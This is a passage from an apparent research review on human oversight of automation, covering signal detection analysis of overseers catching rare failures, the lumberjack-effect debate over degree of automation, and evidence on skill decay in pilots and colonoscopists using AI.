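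In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the wider criticism by defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. They also argued that the concepts are falsifiable. Their reply is stronger for these three concepts than for complacency, which researchers have often inferred from the same misses it is supposed to explain.

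The experiments, though, make it hard to maintain that no evidence could count against complacency. Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted that people would catch fewer failures when reliability stayed constant, and the results could have shown otherwise. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which is evidence against any theory that a reliable machine makes people careless regardless of what else they have to do. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Measuring how often people look, and comparing that with a calculated optimum, would meet both their request and Moray's.

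Innes-Jones proposed that investigators instead ask whether a person missed a risk or saw it and accepted it. Better information may help someone who underestimated a risk, but it won't change the behaviour of someone who weighed it correctly and decided to take it. She also summarised earlier research as suggesting that operators weigh the lower workload of checking less against the risk that the automation will fail.

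### What an ideal observer would catch

An overseer who looks must still decide whether the evidence indicates a failure. Signal detection theory specifies the best policy for this decision. Suppose that each case gives the overseer an impression, x, of how wrong things look. When the machine has worked correctly, x follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the machine has failed, the average is d′ and the spread is the same. An impression of strength x is then

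exp(d′x − d′²/2)

times as likely after a failure as after correct operation. If f is the failure rate, the odds against a failure before looking are (1 − f)/f. The overseer should report a failure when the expression above exceeds

β = ((1 − f) / f) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives a criterion of d′/2 + ln(β)/d′. The catch rate is the share of failures whose impressions lie above this criterion:

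catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln(β)/d′)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal curve that lies below it.

For an observer with a d′ of 2, if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad and half of all cases are failures, β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the catch rate is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If one case in ten is a failure instead, β is 9, its logarithm is about 2.2, and the catch rate is Φ(1 − 1.1), or 46 per cent. The same steps give the rest of the table.

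| Failure rate | β | Catch rate | False alarms, as a share of correct cases | Uncaught failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 79 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 1 |

This observer's attention and eyesight never get worse. The catch rate falls sharply because failures have become so rare that a suspicious impression is usually a false alarm. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would think the observer was severely complacent, although no other policy would lead to fewer errors.

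Such an overseer also contributes little in this example. If the machine fails in one case out of a hundred, a person who never raises an alarm makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them misses. The ideal observer makes about 9.5, counting both misses and false alarms. A thousand careful inspections therefore prevent only about half an error, and a busy person might reasonably skip them.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, β at one failure in a hundred falls from 99 to 1, and the ideal catch rate returns to 84 per cent. Overseers would then raise about 157 false alarms in every 1,000 cases, or nearly 19 for each failure caught. An organisation that asks its overseers to catch most of the rare failures has to either accept about that many interruptions or give the overseers better evidence, which would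 raise d′.

### Lower catch rates and total harm

The number of uncaught failures in the last column of the table is again the failure rate, f, times the miss rate, m, now multiplied by the number of cases, N:

N × f × m

As the machine in the example improves, the share of failures the observer misses rises from 16 per cent to more than 99 per cent, but uncaught failures fall from 79 to 1 per thousand cases. Uncaught failures would increase only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the failure rate shrank.

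Even with an ideal observer, more failures can go uncaught when a machine becomes more reliable. If the failure rate falls from 50 to 35 per cent, the observer's miss rate rises from about 16 to 24 per cent. Uncaught failures then rise from 79 to 86 per thousand, because the miss rate grows by a factor of 1.54 while the failure rate shrinks by a factor of only 1.43. But a miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once the failure rate is below about 8 per cent, even an observer who missed every failure would let fewer through than at the 50 per cent failure rate. If a machine already works 99 per cent of the time and its overseer already misses 90 per cent of its failures, the miss rate can rise only slightly, so it can hardly cancel out further improvements.

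The number of uncaught failures doesn't measure total harm, because some failures may do more harm than others. If h is the average harm from an uncaught failure, total harm is N × f × m × h. In the example, when the failure rate drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, uncaught failures fall to a sixth of their former number, so total harm rises if the average harm from each grows more than sixfold. This could happen if engineers fix the common, minor faults first, or if people trust the better machine with more important work, as they may do with AI.

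An observer who knew that the stakes had risen would lower the criterion, but this might not fully compensate. Suppose that failures go from one in two cases to one in a hundred, while the harm from a miss rises to 99 times the harm from a false alarm. The observer again catches 84 per cent of failures, missing 1.6 per thousand cases instead of 79. At 99 units of harm each, these misses add up to about 157 units, twice as much as before.

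### How people respond to rare targets

In visual search, as in vigilance tests, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. This low-prevalence effect supports the suspicion that part of what looks like complacency towards reliable automation is a response to how rarely it fails.

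A miss rate of 30 per cent is lower than that of an ideal observer who weights misses and false alarms equally. If people's false alarms were as rare as their misses at 50 per cent prevalence, their sensitivity, d′, was about 2.95. An ideal observer with that d′ would miss about 53 per cent of targets at 1 per cent prevalence. People may therefore have given more weight to misses than to false alarms, or they may have adjusted too little to the change in odds. This comparison is rough because people searching a cluttered picture must decide when to stop looking as well as how to interpret a single impression.

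The point at which people stop searching matters a great deal, because a shorter search gathers less evidence. People in the experiment gave correct "nothing there" answers much faster when targets were rare. In other experiments, people who could correct their last response caught mistakes, which suggests that some misses came from answering too quickly. Neither short searches nor hasty answers mean that people have become unable to see the target.

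*Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) tested whether perception also fails, using ordinary search, eye tracking and tasks that presented images in rapid succession. Viewers could not end the search early in the rapid tasks, so early stopping could not explain their misses. The paper concluded that perception fails too. The low-prevalence effect therefore seems to involve a stricter criterion, less searching and some failure to recognise what is in view. The ideal-observer example involves only the stricter criterion, although searching less can also be sensible if time is valuable.

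The effect is larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players screened luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and players found them in only 27 per cent of appearances, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

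With these figures, a rarer item could be missed more often in total than a more common one. An item that appeared in 0.15 per cent of searches and had the average miss rate for its group would be missed 11 times in 10,000 searches, while one that appeared in 1 per cent would be missed 8 times. But most ultra-rare items would have appeared in less than 0.15 per cent of searches. The comparison is also between different items, so some of the rare ones may have been harder to see. And a player loses much less by missing a weapon than an airport does.

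Mitroff and Biggs drew a parallel with radiology, where about 0.5 per cent of mammograms show cancer but fewer than 0.05 per cent show architectural distortion, one sign of it. A radiologist may expect to find cancer occasionally and still almost never see that sign. Similarly, if a machine fails in many different ways, its overseer could see any one kind of failure less often than the overall failure rate suggests, and so be less ready to recognise it.

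### When someone else pays for the miss

People also depart from the optimum in ways that rarity cannot explain. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, people used decision aids with the same three levels of reliability as Bartlett and McCarley's. They came closest to the best possible performance with the worst aid. The formula for combining two sources of evidence helps to explain why. An aid that is right 60 per cent of the time has a d′ of about 0.5 and could raise a person's d′ only from 2 to 2.06, so a person who ignores it loses almost nothing. An aid that is right 96 per cent of the time has a d′ of about 3.5 and could raise the combined d′ to about 4, so people have much more to lose by using it inefficiently, as they did.

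Good use of automation can be described as calibrated trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it is likely to fail, and people who trust it too little reject useful help. But calibrated trust doesn't guarantee that someone will catch most failures. The ideal observer in the example knows the failure rate exactly and still misses 90 per cent of failures when that rate is one in a hundred.

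Lee and See's definition of trust refers to an individual's goals, and an overseer's goals may differ from those of the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a false alarm is as bad as a miss for the overseer, perhaps because a supervisor complains equally about both, while for the public a miss is 99 times as bad. At one failure in a hundred, the best policy for the overseer catches 10 per cent of failures, and the best policy for the public catches 84 per cent. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm to the public, the overseer's policy causes about 894 units per thousand cases and the public's causes about 314. The overseer has made no error of judgement and could have perfectly calibrated trust, yet the public suffers nearly three times as much harm as it would under its own best policy.

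This gap should be smaller for a pilot, who is aboard the aircraft, than for someone who approves decisions about strangers and never hears how they turned out. It grows if an employer rewards speed, because careful checking then lowers the overseer's pay as well as taking effort. It also grows if false alarms annoy colleagues immediately while missed errors are discovered months later in another department. Telling an overseer in this position to trust the machine less would mean asking them to act against their own interests.

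Experience can mislead the individual even when interests align. If a machine fails once in 100,000 cases and each overseer handles 1,000 cases a year, an overseer will encounter a failure about once a century. An organisation with 1,000 such overseers will have about ten failures a year. Nearly every overseer could truthfully report never having seen the machine fail and conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time.

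## Does more automation make its failures harder to handle?

In laboratory experiments, automating more of a task usually improves performance while the automation works, but often leaves people worse at coping when it fails. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, and researchers disagree about whether it holds for professional operators in complex plants.

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, regardless of how reliably it does it. A pump that chooses a dose and delivers it has a higher degree of automation than a hospital alarm that only draws attention to abnormal symptoms, even if the pump is often wrong and the alarm never is. The gauge experiments varied how often the automation failed while its job stayed the same, whereas the experiments on degree of automation vary how much of the task it does.

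### Stages and levels

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, a machine might call attention to a patient's symptoms at the first stage, combine them into a diagnosis at the second, recommend a treatment at the third and deliver it through an infusion pump at the fourth. A hospital can automate one stage without automating the next. For example, a doctor can accept an automatic diagnosis and still choose the treatment herself.

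Each stage can be automated at different levels. When a machine helps to choose an action, it can offer a list of options, pick one and act unless the person vetoes it, or act without consulting anyone. One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it works at a higher level within the same stage, covers later stages, or both. But there is no common scale for comparing a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, so researchers cannot rank every pair of systems.

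### Taking over from a decision aid

The out-of-the-loop problem should get worse as the machine does more, because the person is less involved in the process they may have to take over. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a planning task and several forms of automated decision support. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people in the study took longer to make decisions when they had to go back to working by hand. The slowdown was greatest for people who had used an expert system that acted with their consent. Situation awareness also fell as the degree of automation rose. Endsley and Kiris favoured a medium degree of automation, which would bring some of the benefits while keeping the person involved.

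Manzey and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 56 engineering students, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, a student had to diagnose it, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. One group of 14 always worked without help. The other three groups each had an aid that diagnosed the fault. In one group the aid did only that, in another it also listed the necessary actions, and in the third it carried them out once the student confirmed.

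The students trained on one day and did five 40-minute blocks on another, with six faults in each block. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The aids correctly diagnosed all the regular faults but gave a wrong diagnosis for an extra fault in the fourth block. The experiment therefore included two kinds of failure, a wrong diagnosis in the fourth block and the complete loss of the aid in the fifth.

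| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed and listed actions | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed, listed actions and carried them out | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid produced the best routine performance and the largest drop in reported workload. Students with this aid also identified faults faster, which is odd because all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They seem to have accepted the diagnoses more readily. For the most complex faults, a full check required students to intervene in the system and watch the effect, and those with the most automated aid skipped more of these steps.

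All three aids made students vulnerable to the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the bad advice, though groups of 14 are too small to reveal a moderate difference. Of the 18 students who followed it, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in. After a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, the researchers distinguished this from two other causes: incomplete checking and discounting contrary evidence.

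The degree of automation did affect how well students controlled the system after losing the aid. Students who had used either of the two less automated aids kept the oxygen in range better in the last block than in the first. Those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse, but their ability to diagnose faults did not suffer. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak. The difference in control was statistically significant when they compared the most automated group with the other two combined. A lack of practice could explain the difference, because only the students with the most automated aid had not controlled the system by hand during repairs.

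### Eighteen experiments together

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and then by each outcome. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

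They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two sets of ranks. It compares conditions in pairs and runs from 1, when the two rankings agree on every pair, to −1, when they disagree on every pair. The control results from Manzey and colleagues show how it works. Three aids make three pairs. The two less automated aids tied, and the most automated aid was worse than either, so no pair agrees with the ranking by degree of automation and two disagree. With the usual correction for one tie, tau is

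(0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

This looks like a very strong relationship, although the experimenters called the evidence weak. Tau depends only on the order of the conditions, not on how far apart they are, so in an experiment that compares only two conditions, any significant difference gives exactly 1 or −1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
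| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

Human factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens (2021) explains in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, his slides for a NASA talk, that the tree stands while the automation is correct and falls when the automation fails. The claim is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but reduces situation awareness and worsens performance after a failure.

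The benefit for routine performance is well supported, but the costs are less certain. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns pointed to worse performance with more automation. Of the 11 on situation awareness, five pointed to a loss, four to no difference and two to a gain. One-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction, gave p-values of about 0.03 for performance after a breakdown and just under 0.05 for situation awareness. Testing for effects in either direction would roughly double both figures and put them above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result for workload was not significant even with the one-tailed test.

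The losses appeared much larger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing an action makes people keep track of the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them themselves. They advised designers who worry about people having to take over to leave them some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no medium degree of automation that avoided the losses altogether.

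The figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from the same Berlin research group. Judging by the correlations for the individual experiments, the other four didn't measure performance after a breakdown. One of the two, the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, doesn't support a boundary between diagnosing faults and recommending actions. Students whose aid recommended actions took over as well as students whose aid only diagnosed faults. Performance fell only when the aid carried the actions out.

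Even a real loss after failures does not make a higher degree of automation a bad choice overall. Let r again be the reliability, G the gain in routine performance from automating more, and K the extra loss when the automation fails. Automating more is worthwhile if

r × G > (1 − r) × K

If automation works 99 per cent of the time, the extra harm when it fails has to be more than 99 times the benefit when it works before the extra automation does net harm. In the life-support experiment, oxygen was out of range for about 39 seconds less with the most automated aid than with the least automated one. If the aid broke down in one block out of 100, the breakdown would have to add about 65 minutes of out-of-range time to cancel that gain, but a block lasted only 40 minutes. The result is different when a failure can cause irreversible harm, such as killing the crew, because no reduction in out-of-range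 time during routine operation makes up for that.

### Professional operators

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, argued that the results were weak evidence about complex workplaces. Their *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reports that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that two of those gave military personnel tasks outside or only partly within their expertise. Across the four experiments, the degree of automation had no consistent effect on routine performance. The three that measured situation awareness found no relationship between it and the degree of automation, and the only one that measured takeover after a breakdown found none either.

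Those null results are weak evidence too, because the experiments were small. One military experiment had six participants, and the other had three per condition. The experiment that measured takeover had 20 air traffic controllers. They tended to do worse with a failing aid than with no aid, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The fourth experiment supports the lumberjack effect better than Jamieson and Skraaning's table suggests. Sarter and Schroeder had commercial pilots deal with ice on the aircraft in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole working environment. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Manzey and colleagues report that pilots with either aid did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong. They also report that wrong information did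 more harm with the aid that made recommendations. The table recorded only the routine benefit, because the meta-analysis had a separate category for complete breakdowns and this aid had given bad advice rather than broken down.

Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment of their own, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant followed procedures for testing its pressure relief system. They worked both by hand and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. In every scenario a valve stuck open. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how the crews handled the fault. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

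### Was it a proper test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that the fault was in a valve, which was part of the plant, while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps crews manage faults might well improve their handling of a fault by doing more for them, as long as the system itself does not fail. To test the lumberjack effect, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system stop, recommend a wrong step, or fail to report something critical.

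This objection explains why the crews handled the fault no worse, but not the result for situation awareness. On the lumberjack account, people lose track of a process while the automation is still working, so awareness should have fallen whatever failed later. The second objection is therefore crucial. After each scenario, the experimenters asked operators to judge the importance of various plant parameters. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. Operators could answer well from expertise alone, and questions asked at the end cannot show what they knew when the fault began.

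The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether better performance in normal operation came with worse performance during failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop trouble at higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance did not change. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight because the questions addressed the disputed effect directly. As professionals, the operators may have noticed a danger that did not appear in the four test scenarios, but they may also have been repeating a common belief about automation.

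The last objection was that eight crews might be too few. If more automation worsened performance by half a standard deviation of the differences between crews' scores, a comparison of two conditions with eight crews would detect this only about 23 per cent of the time. It would detect a loss of one full standard deviation about 68 per cent of the time. Repetition may also have hidden an effect, because a crew that has already met one stuck valve is less likely to be surprised by the next.

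In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion. They saw no logical reason to treat null results as uninformative and suspected that any lumberjack effect outside the laboratory was trivially small. They have a point about practice, since an effect too small to show up in expert crews may not matter much to a designer. But a null result is good evidence that an effect is small only if the experiment would probably have detected a larger one. Their experiment, with eight crews, was sensitive enough to detect a large rise in measured situation awareness, but it could still have missed a moderate loss in performance.

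Later commentary proposed Bayesian analysis as a better way to settle the matter. An ordinary significance test can reject the hypothesis of no effect but cannot support it. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can favour either one. Suppose that the difference between a crew's scores in two conditions has a standard deviation of 1 from crew to crew. One hypothesis is that the average difference is zero. The other is that it lies somewhere on a normal curve around zero with a standard deviation of s. If n crews show an average difference of exactly zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

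√(1 + n × s²)

With eight crews and s equal to 1, the Bayes factor for no effect is 3, which is weak evidence. With s equal to 0.5, it is about 1.7. To reach 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence, researchers would need 99 crews in the first case and 396 in the second. A Bayesian analysis would accurately measure how much evidence the nuclear experiment provides about performance, but on these assumptions eight crews could not provide strong evidence of no effect.

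### What counts as a failure

The dispute over the valve led Jamieson and Skraaning to argue, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others. They used aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In experiments, an automatic function usually stops or goes wrong for no apparent reason. In service, automation may work as designed but act on false data from a sensor, or it may compensate for an equipment fault and hide it from the crew. From the operator's position, these are failures of the automation even if its software is correct.

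This somewhat weakens Wickens and colleagues' first objection, because operators do have to deal with faults in the equipment underneath an automatic system. But the objection still partly holds, because a crew whose procedure system works has help that a crew with a broken one lacks. A higher degree of automation could easily make people better at handling a broken valve and worse at handling a broken procedure system.

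Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that degree of automation is a useful concept for designers. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had taught pilots a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Several airlines dropped the hierarchy after using it in service, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. This is a good reason not to expect a level on a scale to predict how a crew will perform. It doesn't settle whether pilots who let the computer choose every action cope worse when it chooses wrongly, but the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study did.

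Outside the laboratory, the evidence best supports a modest version of the lumberjack effect, in which an aid that recommends actions can do more harm when it is wrong than one that only describes the situation. Evidence that professionals take over less well after a complete breakdown is much weaker. The nuclear crews' only task was to work through a procedure, and they may have used the time that the automation saved them to watch the plant. The 2014 meta-analysis does not support this explanation, since the number of competing tasks did not seem to affect the size of the losses, but only four of its experiments involved a single task. A decisive experiment would measure routine performance in many professional crews and then have the aid itself fail once, without warning.

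## How quickly do unused skills fade?

Manual skills that people once learned well can survive years of light use, while skill at planning and diagnosis can fade within months. Newcomers who never do a job by hand may not acquire its skills at all. An overseer may need some of these skills much more than others.

### Flying by hand

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of how pilots forget instrument flying, or controlling an aircraft from its instruments instead of the view outside. They trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying, and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

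Airline pilots are in a different position, because they fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had once had considerable practice at flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to maintain their skills, but only two ever practised with the flight director off as well.

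The pilots' hand-flying was largely intact. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, and 7 when they steered by hand with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. After an abandoned landing, pilots steering by hand strayed that far in 12 of 32 cases with both aids and 2 of 32 without them, a statistically significant difference. If the pilots had lost their manual skill, they should have done worst with the least help. These errors look more like trouble combining manual steering with an automatic throttle, which Casner and colleagues suspected contributed to those during the arrival.

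Other researchers have found clearer signs of decline. In 2010 Ebbatson and colleagues reported that how well airline pilots flew by hand depended on how much they had done it recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, measured how far pilots drifted from the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. Some of the difference may have other causes, because airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, but we would expect this pattern if the skill depends on use.

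These findings are compatible with Casner's because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle on the pilot's indicator reached the end of its scale, whereas an average deviation can show sloppier flying well within safe limits. They described the pilots as having a degree of "rustiness". Bainbridge's suggestion that an experienced operator may become a novice again therefore looks too strong for hand-flying, at least among pilots who still do a little of it.

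### Keeping track and finding faults

The same pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by older radio beacons, without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. None had practised this recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven were at least two nautical miles off in judging where to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four did not begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one completed the exercise without any such error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

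Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instrument faults, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
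| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did badly at working out the cause and limiting the damage. With the faulty airspeed readings, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Fourteen lowered the nose in response to the first warning, but only five added thrust.

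This experiment cannot show how fast the skills faded, or even that all of them did, because nobody tested the pilots before they moved to automated aircraft and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. The case for decay is fairly strong for navigation, since all 16 pilots reported thorough training in it and no recent practice. It is weaker for diagnosis, because three of the 16 said they had not had considerable initial training in puzzling instrument readings, and those who had practised such problems in recent airline courses did no better than the rest. Some pilots may never have had a general skill at diagnosis, only familiarity with a few standard failures.

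Casner and colleagues thought pilots might keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. The reason for this link is also unclear. Years of inattention may have eroded the pilots' skills, or daydreaming during the test may have caused errors without any loss of skill.

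### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

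The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison like this cannot prove deskilling, because the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It equals

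p × s

where p is the share of patients who have an adenoma and s is the share of those patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Suppose that p was 35.5 per cent and s was 80 per cent before the AI arrived, which gives 28.4 per cent. The rate would drop to 22.4 per cent if s fell to 63 per cent and the patients stayed the same. It would drop just as far if p fell to 28 per cent and the doctors were as good as ever. Statistical adjustment can remove the effect of patient characteristics that somebody recorded, but not of those that nobody did.

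The mix of patients probably did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. For more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, the researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate.

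An earlier trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. If neither the patients nor the doctors had changed, AI should have lifted the rate from 28.4 to about 34 per cent, but the rate in examinations with AI was 25.3 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI made up for part of a loss of skill, and that earlier trials may have overstated its benefits by comparing it with unaided doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But a group of patients with fewer adenomas would also lower the rates both with and without AI.

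The fall was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, a drop that accounts for nearly two-thirds of the overall decline. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

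Comparison with similar clinics that did not introduce AI would have helped show how much of the decline was due to AI. If detection at those clinics had fallen by four points over the same months, AI could have explained only about two of the six points lost at the Polish centres. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the change.

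Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost a skill. They still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and three months is a short time to forget habits built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused, and cited an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping to detect growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the machine's marker might search less actively without it. That would be closer to complacency than to forgetting, and it might disappear soon after the doctor stopped using AI.

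### After the AI is gone

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they called skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detection system might practise frame-by-frame searching less and put the effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish data do not show that the doctors redirected their effort this way. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

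In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used a detection system. Across 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
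|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. But the confidence interval for the experienced group is wide enough to include both a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one, and a rise to about 31 per cent.

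The Norwegian trial also differed in that its last phase came after the AI had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the system. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has followed the same doctors through both situations. The Norwegian trial also lacked a comparison group, and its less experienced doctors took well over a year to complete it. They may have been improving through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

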